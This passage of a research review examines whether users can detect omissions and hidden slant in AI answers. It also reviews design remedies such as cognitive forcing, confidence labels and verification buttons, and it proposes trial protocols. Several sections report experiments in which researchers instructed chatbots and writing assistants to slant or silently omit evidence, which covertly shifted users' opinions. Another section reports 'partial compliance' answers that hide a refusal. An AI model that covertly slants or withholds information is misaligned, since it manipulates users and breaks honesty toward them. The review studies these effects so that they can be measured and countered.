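Eight errors in 40 answers might make people more alert than they are at home, so the comparison between groups would be more trustworthy than the scores. Participants could look things up, and the researchers would record how often they did.

To detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between any two groups, the trial would need about 390 people in each, or 1,560 in all. If it lost participants at the rate Rani and colleagues did, it would need to start with more than 2,400. If discrimination improved in the groups with no extra feedback, people would be learning from ordinary use, as the hopeful argument predicts. If it improved only in the groups with extra feedback, people would be able to learn but would not be learning from ordinary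 use. The tests just before and after the six-month change would show how much of that learning carried over to the new model.

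## Can users allow for what an AI leaves out?

An omission is harder to catch than a false statement because it gives the user no claim to check. Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, point out that a source can support everything in a summary that still omits a decision, quantity or condition that changes the meaning. A user can allow for such a gap only if she already knows the subject or has reason to suspect the answer is incomplete.

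### Experts and AI checkers

People who know a subject well notice when an AI's answer leaves something out. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts reviewed AI answers about research papers, and all ten brought up incomplete answers without being asked. One answer discussed computational difficulties but omitted the scaling problem that was the main reason for all of them. The experts worried that people who hadn't read a paper closely wouldn't know when an answer had ignored an important part of it.

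Asking a second AI to check the first may not help much. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested AI judges on clinical notes, comparing each faulty note with a clean version. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when something had been added or altered, but between 0.50 and 0.63 when something had been left out. Even the best version reached only 0.68 when the missing fact was critical.

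Karkehabadi and colleagues propose a different automatic test. It changes one fact in the source document and measures how much this alters the probability that a language model assigns to the summary. If the probability hardly changes, the summary probably left that fact out. But the test requires the source and a particular fact to check, and someone reading a chatbot's answer often has neither.

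### Learning from summaries

Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun's *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people that tested whether people learn less deeply from AI summaries than from web links. Hedrih (2026) describes several of them in *Learning from AI summaries leads to shallower knowledge than web search*. In the first, 1,104 people imagined that a friend wanted advice on planting a vegetable garden. They learned about the topic using either Google or ChatGPT, then wrote the advice. Another experiment compared Google's ordinary results with its AI Overviews.

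People who learned from AI summaries spent less time learning than web searchers did and put less thought into their advice, which was shorter and less original. They seem to have had some sense of the difference, since they also reported learning fewer new things. That is more encouraging than the false sense of understanding that Eleftheriou and colleagues found among students with a standard chatbot. But people can know they learned little without knowing what the summary left out.

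These experiments are weaker evidence about omissions than they first appear. In one, 1,979 people received the same information, either as linked websites or as a ChatGPT-style summary. The summary left nothing out, so the difference in depth probably arose because its readers did less work. Melumad and Yun also judged depth partly from the advice people wrote, and participants' pay didn't depend on its quality. Someone who cared less about the task might have written less even if she knew as much.

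Other studies had conflicting results. *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025) found that students gave more accurate answers after learning from a language model than after using a search engine. *Easy Come, Easy Go?* (2024) compared books, the web and a chatbot, and found no significant difference in the depth of the diagrams people drew to show how ideas were connected. People who used books may have remembered more later.

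### One-sided questions

People can also filter the evidence themselves through the questions they ask. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) had 115 Americans research a controversial topic, such as whether the government should provide universal health care, and write a short essay about it. Some used a conventional search engine and others a chatbot based on GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same balanced collection of 47 documents.

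For each person, Sharma and colleagues took the percentage of queries that favoured the person's existing opinion and subtracted the percentage that went against it. The result averaged 1.5 points with web search, 15 with the chatbot and 16 with the chatbot that gave links. People made about three and a half queries each, so a 15-point difference is roughly half a query.

This lean had no visible effect on the essays, which favoured the writer's existing opinion by about 35 points in every group. People's stated opinions didn't change detectably either. But when the researchers then showed everyone one article they were likely to agree with and one they weren't, the chatbot users preferred the agreeable one by 1.8 or 1.9 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.8 for web searchers.

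Web searchers could also be selective about which links they opened. On average, they clicked 4.5 links to articles that agreed with them and 3.3 to articles that disagreed. Leaving out neutral articles, that is also a gap of about 15 percentage points, so the searchers seem to have been about as one-sided in what they read as the chatbot users were in what they asked.

Sharma and colleagues' second experiment comes closest to testing hidden filtering. It compared the neutral chatbot with versions that the researchers instructed to favour one side and limited to neutral documents and documents from that side. About a third of the 223 participants used a chatbot that agreed with them, and another third used one that disagreed.

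People noticed when the chatbot was biased against their views. They rated it 2.64 on a five-point scale, where 3 meant unbiased and lower scores meant a bias against the user's opinion, compared with 3.05 for the neutral chatbot. The chatbot that agreed with its users scored 3.28, which was not detectably different from neutral, though with about 75 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a small difference. The result suggests that people are least likely to notice an omission when the missing views are ones they already reject.

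The agreeable chatbot also changed what people asked next. Its users' queries leaned towards their own opinion by 43 points, compared with 16 for users of the neutral chatbot. Harm could build up this way, since slanted answers prompted one-sided questions, which can lead to more slanted answers. The chatbot that disagreed with its users did not make their questions detectably more balanced.

*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) shows a similar problem with choices instead of arguments. People looked for live events using a chatbot, a conventional set of filters, or both. Those who wanted a particular artist or team did as well with the chatbot as with the filters. Those who were just browsing valued their choices less with only the chatbot, apparently because they never saw a menu of the kinds of event on offer, which would have reminded them of options they hadn't thought to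 ask about, and they picked something near the top of the chatbot's list. Having both tools removed almost all of this loss.

### Assistants with a hidden slant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others received suggestions as they typed from GPT-3, an early language model, which the researchers had secretly instructed to favor one side. People who had these suggestions were about twice as likely to argue for that side as those who wrote alone.

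Their opinions also shifted, by about 0.2 standard deviations in either direction. In a later survey, 45% of people whose assistant had favoured social media called it good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. Only 10% of people noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced when the assistant shared their opinion, and 30% when it didn't. Jakesch and colleagues asked people only afterwards what they had originally thought, so the division between those two groups is approximate, but the difference matches the pattern in Sharma and colleagues' experiment.

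Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others then ran two experiments to test whether a warning helps. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 1,485 people in the first experiment wrote about standardized testing in schools. Those who received suggestions in favour of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that view, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote alone. About 30% of those who received the suggestions accepted none of the suggested words, yet their opinions also shifted.

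The second experiment had 1,097 participants and covered subjects such as the death penalty and fracking. The researchers measured participants' opinions weeks beforehand. They warned some people in advance that the assistant was biased and told others immediately afterwards, but neither group's opinions shifted less than those of people who weren't told.

A warning may fail because it doesn't supply the missing arguments. The calculation about filtered evidence showed that suspecting a filter is much less useful than knowing what it removes. Writing with an assistant may also keep people from thinking of the missing arguments themselves. *Reactive Writers* (2026) found that people who write with an opinionated assistant spend less effort recalling their own ideas and more judging and developing the AI's. A writer could be sceptical of every suggestion and still never think of the opposing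 arguments. This would explain why, in Williams-Ceci's first experiment, people who read the same arguments as a list before writing shifted their views less.

The assistants in these experiments may mostly have affected which of people's own ideas came to mind. Jakesch and colleagues' control group wrote many sentences both for and against social media without help, so people already knew arguments on both sides. The experiments provide less evidence about what happens when an AI omits a fact the user has never heard.

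Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, chose topics that most people know little about, such as an American wildlife law from 1900. They had 299 Democrats and Republicans discuss these with a version of GPT-3.5 that was liberal, conservative or neutral. In about four-fifths of cases, people began by asking what the topic was. In five of eight comparisons, the opinions of people who used a liberal or conservative version moved significantly towards its slant, relative to those of people who used the neutral version.

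Participants also divided a city's spare money among four services, before and after talking to the chatbot. Democrats who talked to the conservative version cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points and raised education's by 5.0. All three versions used much the same persuasion techniques, so much of the slant came from which considerations they emphasized. The conservative version, for example, talked more about security.

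Fisher and colleagues asked people who had used a slanted chatbot whether it was biased, and 54% said yes, close to the half that guessing would produce. Those who recognized the bias were swayed about as much as those who didn't. This is weaker evidence than the failed warnings, because the researchers couldn't randomly assign who noticed the bias, and they caution that the sample may have been too small to reveal a difference.

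All these experiments used deliberately strong slants, so they show that a hidden slant can move people's views, but not how much current products do. Some users may not realize that an AI selected what they read. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), about 20% of participants answered incorrectly when asked whether the search page had contained an AI summary.

### Refusals and softened answers

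A chatbot can give a general answer without the specifics instead of openly refusing. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) calls this "partial compliance" and says it creates an "illusion of compliance", because the answer contains no apology or other sign of refusal.

*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) summarizes earlier research in which people disliked unexplained refusals more than answers that gave safe general information and held back harmful details. These people may have noticed the omission and been content with the rest, or they may have thought the answer was complete. In either case, a developer that wants good ratings has a reason to have its AI give partial answers instead of refusing.

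That reason is weaker if the alternative is a refusal with an explanation. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) compared five groups of about 120 people and measured how negatively they viewed AI refusals:

| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Few refusals | 3.22 | 2.92 |
| Many refusals | 3.38 | 3.02 |

A group that received no refusals scored 3.08, so people who received many explained refusals viewed refusals no more negatively than people who received none. But these scores measure how people felt about refusals, not whether they looked for the answer elsewhere.

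There is little direct evidence on whether people notice a softened answer or search elsewhere after receiving one. The argument that hidden filtering does cumulative harm depends on users neither noticing omissions nor making up for them, so this is its weakest point. The experiments with slanted assistants suggest that many people don't notice a strong slant. A single fact missing from an ordinary answer is probably harder to notice, but it may also do less harm. Someone who never notices a gap may still fill it by accident, for instance by reading the news or talking to a friend.

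### Comparison with earlier media

People also fail to allow for what other sources leave out. In one experiment in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, participants researched whether people are born gay using search results that favoured one side. The number who chose that side rose 17.8%, from 135 before the search to 159 after it. Fisher and colleagues cite an estimate that the television channel Fox News, which launched in 1996, persuaded 3% to 8% of its viewers to vote Republican.

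An AI that omits evidence does extra harm only if it is worse than what its user would otherwise have read. Someone who switches from a partisan newspaper to a mildly slanted chatbot may end up better informed. Readers usually know a newspaper's politics, but if warnings about a slanted assistant don't help users allow for its omissions, that knowledge may not help readers much either. Reading a rival newspaper as well probably protects them better.

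An AI that summarizes a wide range of sources could also show people more than they would have found alone. Sharma and colleagues suggest that their neutral chatbot gave fairly balanced answers even to one-sided questions, which would explain why its users' essays were no more one-sided than those of web searchers.

*From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) measured the variety of content people saw, using Shannon entropy, which rises by one bit when the number of equally common categories doubles. Variety rose by 1.24 bits with an AI that started the conversation, equivalent to 2.4 times as many categories. It rose by 0.58 bits with search, equivalent to 1.5 times as many. A chatbot that waited for people to ask did no better than search. The groups had only about 14 people each, and people can see more kinds of content without seeing both sides of a dispute. But the result suggests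 that an AI can widen or narrow what people see, depending on how it works.

### Measuring whether the harm adds up

The experiments with slanted assistants measured people's views soon after they had used one. Whether the effect would build up over many sessions depends on how much of it lasts from one to the next. Suppose each session moves someone's opinion by 0.2 standard deviations, as in Jakesch and colleagues' experiment:

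| Share of the shift that lasts until the next session | After 1 session | After 5 sessions | After 20 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Half | 0.20 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Four-fifths | 0.20 | 0.67 | 0.99 |

In practice, later sessions would probably add less, since people would have heard most of the arguments before. But the table shows that we can't distinguish a small, passing effect from a large, lasting one using a single session. Surveying participants again a week later would help.

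*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* is a useful model for a longer study because it measured people's judgements before they saw the AI's answers, then exposed them to those answers repeatedly. Participants judged whether sets of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad. They made 150 judgements alone, then 300 more in which they saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. They changed their answer about a third of the time when the AI's answer differed from theirs, and interacting with the AI made their own judgements more biased. But the AI's answers were always visible, so the experiment tested the effect of open disagreement, not omission.

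Researchers could directly measure how hidden omissions accumulate by having people use a chatbot for six months to follow a dozen unfamiliar subjects on which good evidence exists, such as whether particular transport schemes reduced traffic. On half of the subjects, chosen at random for each person, the chatbot would silently omit some of the evidence on one side. It would answer fully on the rest.

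Every month, participants would judge how likely various claims were to be true, list the main evidence on each side and say whether they thought anything was missing. The harm would be accumulating if their errors on the filtered subjects kept growing relative to their errors on the other subjects, but not if the gap appeared in the first month and then stayed the same. A final test some months after the filtering ended would show whether the gap had faded.

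Participants would be free to read anything else. *The New Shape of Search* (2026) uses activity logs to track how often people visit the web after a session with an AI. Similar logs could show whether participants checked other sources more often on the filtered subjects. If they did, they would be making up for omissions even if they couldn't say what was missing.

The study should include a second group that knows what kind of evidence the chatbot leaves out, and a third that follows the same topics through ordinary search and news. The third group would show whether the filtered chatbot was any worse than the sources it replaced. By the usual formula, each group would need about 200 people to detect an average gap of 0.2 standard deviations between each person's filtered and unfiltered topics. Measuring how the gap grows would take more people.

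Participants would have to agree in advance that some answers might be incomplete, and the researchers would give them the missing evidence at the end. That agreement would probably make them more suspicious than ordinary users, so the study might underestimate the harm.

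## Can design keep users reasoning and calibrated?

Some researchers think that the effects of AI depend on how developers build it and how people use it, rather than on whether people use it. Marchal and colleagues, for instance, expect well-calibrated AI to strengthen human judgement and poorly aligned AI to weaken it. The best evidence for this view so far comes from Bastani and colleagues' trial, in which a tutor version of GPT-4 gave hints and did no detectable harm to performance on the later exam.

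Most experiments on remedies measure how often people follow wrong advice while the AI is still there. That rate is useful to know, but it could fall without any change in what people can do alone. These experiments don't test whether a remedy leaves people better at reasoning once the AI is gone, or whether it brings their confidence closer to their accuracy.

### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that interrupts people so that they think before accepting an AI's answer. Designers borrowed the idea from medicine and aviation, which use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for the same purpose. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested it on 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace in order to cut carbohydrates. Some saw a simulated AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer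 first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. The AI was right 75% of the time. These are the shares of people who picked the right ingredient to replace:

| | All questions | Questions the AI got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| AI with explanation | 56% | 8% |
| AI with cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing cut over-reliance from 64% to 48%, but people without AI still did far better on the questions the AI got wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing made people do worse when the AI was right. Based on the averages, people in the forcing conditions got about 67% of those questions right, compared with 72% for people who saw the AI's suggestion immediately.

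On those figures, forcing improves accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If the AI were right 95% of the time and people behaved the same way, forcing would lower accuracy by about four percentage points. This is a rough estimate from small differences, but a remedy that broke even with a mediocre AI in 2021 could easily reduce overall accuracy with a much better one.

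Later attempts have not clearly done better. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One prompt asked people to identify the assumptions behind the plan, and another asked what would happen if a step changed. People accepted faulty work least often with the assumptions prompt and most often with the what-if prompt, but neither group differed detectably from people who had no prompt. In the adjusted analysis, people with the assumptions prompt had lower odds of giving accurate feedback than people with no prompt, which contradicts the raw scores.

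A simpler approach is to delay the AI. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people to imagine they sat on a city council. A company had contaminated the town's water and was offering to help deal with it if the city dropped its lawsuits. Participants had seven documents of varying quality and either 10 or 30 minutes to write an essay justifying their decision. They could use a chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third, all of it or none. Essays earned points mainly for valid arguments and for citing and evaluating sources:

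| Chatbot available | Essay score, 10 minutes | Essay score, 30 minutes | Documents recalled, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 3.80 | 4.51 | 2.23 |
| Throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 | 2.03 |
| Last third | 1.86 | 5.77 | 2.56 |
| Never | 2.75 | 5.76 | 2.99 |

With 10 minutes, early access to the chatbot clearly beat late access, which left many people too little time to use it. With 30 minutes, late access did better. The overall reversal is unlikely to be due to chance, though the gaps between individual groups at 30 minutes could be. People who began with the chatbot gained little from the extra 20 minutes, while those who got it late gained 3.9 points.

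When participants had 30 minutes, those with late access to the chatbot made about as many arguments as those with no access, but their essays were less one-sided. Eight people who had argued only against the company's offer added an average of about two arguments for it once they could consult the chatbot.

The recall test was this experiment's closest measure of what people could do alone. People with the chatbot throughout remembered fewer documents than people without it, and late access avoided most of that loss. However, recalling documents after a few minutes is very different from reasoning well a month later. Participants in every group rated their own critical thinking about equally, so delaying the chatbot did not visibly improve their self-knowledge.

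Restricting access doesn't always help learners either. In *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*, 190researchblog reports that unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor improved learning in an experiment by Fischer, Rau and Rilke. The 334 university students prepared for an economics exam with a textbook alone or with one of two kinds of access to the tutor.

### Showing confidence and sources

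Another remedy is to show people how much to trust each answer. *When Should I Trust This* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) is by far the largest test of this. Four of its six authors list an affiliation with Meta, which makes its own chatbot. Each of 5,151 American adults saw a screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about snake plant care, a physics problem or the dose of a blood-pressure drug. The answer was right or wrong, and it came with a confidence label, a percentage, source icons, some combination of words and sources, or nothing.

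People could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. On a five-point accuracy scale, they rated right answers 3.78 on average and wrong ones 3.63. Among people who saw a confidence indicator, high confidence raised the rating by about 0.15 compared with low confidence, whether the answer was right or wrong. An indicator that always matched the truth would therefore widen the gap between right and wrong answers from 0.15 to about 0.3 points, and one that was always wrong would reduce it to about zero.

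After rating the answer, participants learned whether it was correct, and from then on the type of indicator made no detectable difference to their trust. This is only weak evidence against the indicators, because people who already know whether an answer is wrong don't need a label predicting it. The small effect beforehand is more disappointing, although people might pay more attention to a label on an answer to their own question than to one on a screenshot of someone else's.

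People also disagree about what the labels mean. In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that participants interpreted a confidence percentage as the chance that the answer was right, the share of the answer that was right, or how faithfully it followed its source. One person thought high confidence meant that the AI had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Even a well-calibrated 85% would give her a reason to check less than she should.

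Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, found a much larger effect. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each one alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer marked as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right half the time. After participants saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the AI's confidence matched its correctness, and by 2 points when it didn't.

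Fregosi and colleagues used "calibrated" to mean that right answers came with high confidence and wrong answers with low confidence. That is perfect discrimination, which is far more than calibration requires and more than current language models can offer. The 20-point gain is therefore closer to an upper limit than to a prediction of what users would gain in practice. Every participant also saw matched scores on one fixed set of puzzles and mismatched scores on another, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the gap.

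Accurate confidence scores can help people decide which answers to accept, as Dhuliawala and colleagues' betting experiment also showed. This improves people's calibration about the AI's answers while the scores are available and accurate. Neither Warren's nor Fregosi's team tested whether people reasoned better afterwards without the AI.

### Giving people a way to check

A developer could instead make checking easier. In Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify*, 477 people asked a health question to a chatbot that always gave false information. One example was a claim that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Penn State). Some participants saw only a small warning icon. Some had to click a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, some could choose whether to click it,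 and some had no such option.

The warning icon alone did not reduce trust in the chatbot, but people who clicked to check became more sceptical. Nearly half of participants checked when it was optional. They may have been more doubtful from the start, so the condition that required checking is a fairer test of whether checking itself helps.

Because the chatbot was always wrong, a button that made people doubt everything would have counted as a success. Liao and Sundar would have needed to include some correct answers to test whether checking improves calibration, and a task without the button to test whether checking improves reasoning.

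Yazan (2026) found that people with access to both a chatbot and web search still over-relied on the chatbot. Those who consulted further AI sources were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. Participants chose how to check the chatbot's answers, so this doesn't prove that a second chatbot is the better check.

### Training the user

Education may help if software design can't do enough. *Training novices to think, or giving them LLMs* (Asirvatham, Betti and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 1,053 first-year students, which Bocconi University in Milan and OpenAI published in August 2026. Four of the twelve authors worked for OpenAI at the time, one as a paid contractor. OpenAI sells the product the trial tested, so its involvement is a reason to look closely at the design.

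Some students played a game that taught causal reasoning, which meant explaining why an idea should work and when it would fail. The others played a version without this teaching. Students then had 45 minutes to write a recommendation of up to 180 words on how Bocconi could get more alumni to know about and use its merchandise shop. In each group, some classes could use ChatGPT with GPT-4o and others could not.

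Training changed how students reasoned. They more often explained mechanisms (by about 0.55 standard deviations) and stated the conditions under which their ideas would fail (by about 0.85). Their ideas were also more varied. These effects held when students also had ChatGPT. Training didn't raise their marks, but ChatGPT raised them by 0.86 points from an average of 2.09 out of 5. The graders rewarded conventional marketing advice, and students who wrote about how their ideas could fail tended to score lower.

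This is mildly good news about unaided reasoning, since students who had the training but no ChatGPT also reasoned differently. But Asirvatham and colleagues had told trained students to use what they had just learned. The trial therefore shows that students can follow such an instruction with a chatbot open, but it doesn't show that they would use the training unprompted a month later. The researchers also assigned whole classes to each condition, and with only 13 classes, a few unusual ones could have affected the results.

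OpenAI's *Better answers, broader thinking* (2026) offers only weak evidence for its claim that students "weren't simply handing over their assignments to ChatGPT." The paper acknowledges that the trial's design doesn't trace how students thought, and students who had ChatGPT without the training explained mechanisms no more than students who had neither. Nobody took a later test without ChatGPT, and the published results don't cover students' confidence.

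Training people directly in calibration has had worse results. In the second experiment of Cau and Spano's *Beyond Awareness* (2025), 159 people made 20 predictions about other people's incomes and got feedback on their accuracy and on whether they were overconfident. They then made 20 more predictions, with or without AI. Those who continued without AI became neither more accurate nor better calibrated.

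People who got AI advice for the second 20 predictions became more accurate, and those who had to answer before seeing the advice also became better calibrated. Cau and Spano attribute this to people copying the AI's predictions and confidence instead of judging them critically. If so, calibration improved because people had the AI's help, not because their own judgment got better.

### Who wants friction?

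Users may not want a remedy even if it works. Ghosh and colleagues' participants found the what-if prompt more helpful, although people who used it accepted the most faulty work. In the meal experiment, people who trusted and liked a system more tended to do worse when its AI was wrong. Fregosi and colleagues' participants rated advice as more useful when it came with high confidence (2.48 versus 1.87 on a four-point scale).

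A developer that chose designs by asking users which they preferred would therefore tend to pick confident answers and the less effective prompt. Because users can easily switch products, a developer that adds delays on its own also risks losing customers to one that doesn't. That risk may be smaller than developers fear, though. Buçinca and colleagues found that forcing functions made the system seem more complex to people but didn't detectably reduce their desire to use it.

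There is also an objection in principle to slowing users down to improve their thinking. A developer that does this without asking them is practising epistemic paternalism as Simpson defines it. This is milder than hidden filtering, because users can see the delay and eventually get all the evidence, but it takes up their time and can hurt them. In Zhi and colleagues' experiment, among people given only 10 minutes, those who had to wait for the chatbot wrote the worst essays. An experienced nurse who wants to confirm a dose she already half remembers doesn't need a reflection exercise first. Schools have a stronger case than developers for imposing friction, because pupils are there to learn and teachers already decide when pupils may use a calculator.

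Designers can meet the objection of principle by letting people choose. Someone could switch on a mode that asks for her own answer first, and switch it off when she is in a hurry. But this works only if the people who need the mode use it, or if people use it for the answers where it would help.

The evidence so far is discouraging. Yazan found that people's decisions to check depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, not on the particular answer. Some checked whatever the chatbot told them, and others trusted it by default. Suppose half of users check every answer, half check none, and a check catches 80% of errors. The trusting half would catch no errors, even though the average of 40% across all users would look like a moderate success.

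People describe their own habits more favourably. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 American chatbot users, only 39 people said they never verified answers, and 39% said they double-checked when the subject was important. If these reports are accurate, people do focus some of their checking where it matters. But a question's importance is easier to recognise than an error in the answer, so a user who knows that a question about her medication is important may still not suspect that the answer is wrong.

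These findings concern decisions made one answer at a time. People might choose better if they set a rule in advance. Researchers could test this by asking people whether they would want a mode with friction, then assigning modes at random regardless of their answers. If friction helped only those who had asked for it, letting people choose would not reduce the benefit. If it helped those who had declined it just as much, they would miss out if given the choice, but developers and users would at least know how much benefit was being lost. A default that people can switch off might then be a fair compromise.

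### A protocol for testing a remedy

A developer or a school could test whether a remedy works in a three-stage trial that randomly assigns people to an ordinary assistant, the same assistant with the remedy, or no AI.

1. **Unaided baseline.** Everyone answers 30 questions alone and says how likely each answer is to be right, from 0 to 100%.
2. **Assisted use with known errors.** People work in their assigned groups for several weeks. In one session they answer 40 questions, and the AI groups receive a current model's real mistakes on eight of them. Each question comes with a right answer for some people and a wrong one for others, so that a hard puzzle can't pass for a bad design. Everyone rates their confidence again.
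3. **Delayed unaided tests.** Everyone answers new questions of similar difficulty the next day and a month later, with no AI, no remedy and the same confidence ratings.

To test a confidence display, the organisers also need to control how accurate its scores are. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes a simple way to do this with a simulated assistant. For each question, a computer draws a confidence score at random between 50% and 95%, then makes the answer right with that probability. The assistant is therefore perfectly calibrated and right 72.5% of the time on average. To make the assistant overconfident, the computer shows the same scores but makes the answers right less often.

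Each comparison answers a different question:

| Comparison | Measure | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary assistant and no AI | Delayed unaided scores | Whether ordinary use leaves people worse off |
| Remedy and ordinary assistant | Delayed unaided scores | Whether the remedy protects reasoning |
| Remedy and ordinary assistant | Scores where the AI was wrong, and where it was right | Whether people rely more selectively or just trust less |
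| Remedy and ordinary assistant | Confidence in right and wrong answers | Whether people can better tell which answers to believe |
| Baseline and delayed tests, across groups | Unaided confidence minus accuracy | Whether people's view of their own ability has drifted |
| Next day and a month later | Gap between groups | Whether the effect lasts |

Adjusting for baseline scores also reduces the number of participants the trial needs. If baseline scores correlate at 0.7 with later ones, detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations takes about 200 people per group instead of about 390. A single school would still be too small, so several would have to run the trial together, preferably assigning pupils individually rather than by class. When the trial ends, or sooner if a mistake could do harm, researchers should tell participants which answers were wrong.

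Suppose the results after a month looked like this, in percent, with every group having started at 50% accuracy and 60% confidence:

| | With AI, AI right | With AI, AI wrong | Alone, accuracy | Alone, confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 62 | 70 |
| Ordinary assistant | 90 | 25 | 55 | 69 |
| Assistant with remedy | 85 | 40 | 61 | 74 |

The remedy almost completely protected users' reasoning. They scored 61% when working alone, compared with 62% for people who never had AI. But it barely improved their calibration. When working alone, they were 13 points overconfident, compared with 14 for users of the ordinary assistant and 8 for people without AI. Researchers who measured only one of these outcomes would have judged the remedy a success or a failure depending on which one they chose.

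Whether to adopt the remedy would depend on what the AI is for. If the real assistant is right 95% of the time, people with the remedy get about 83% of assisted questions right, four percentage points fewer than with the ordinary version, but they gain six points on questions they answer alone. If every question counts equally, the remedy raises overall accuracy only for people who do more than 40% of their work without AI. A pupil with exams to sit is much more likely to fit that description than an office worker who has the assistant open all day.
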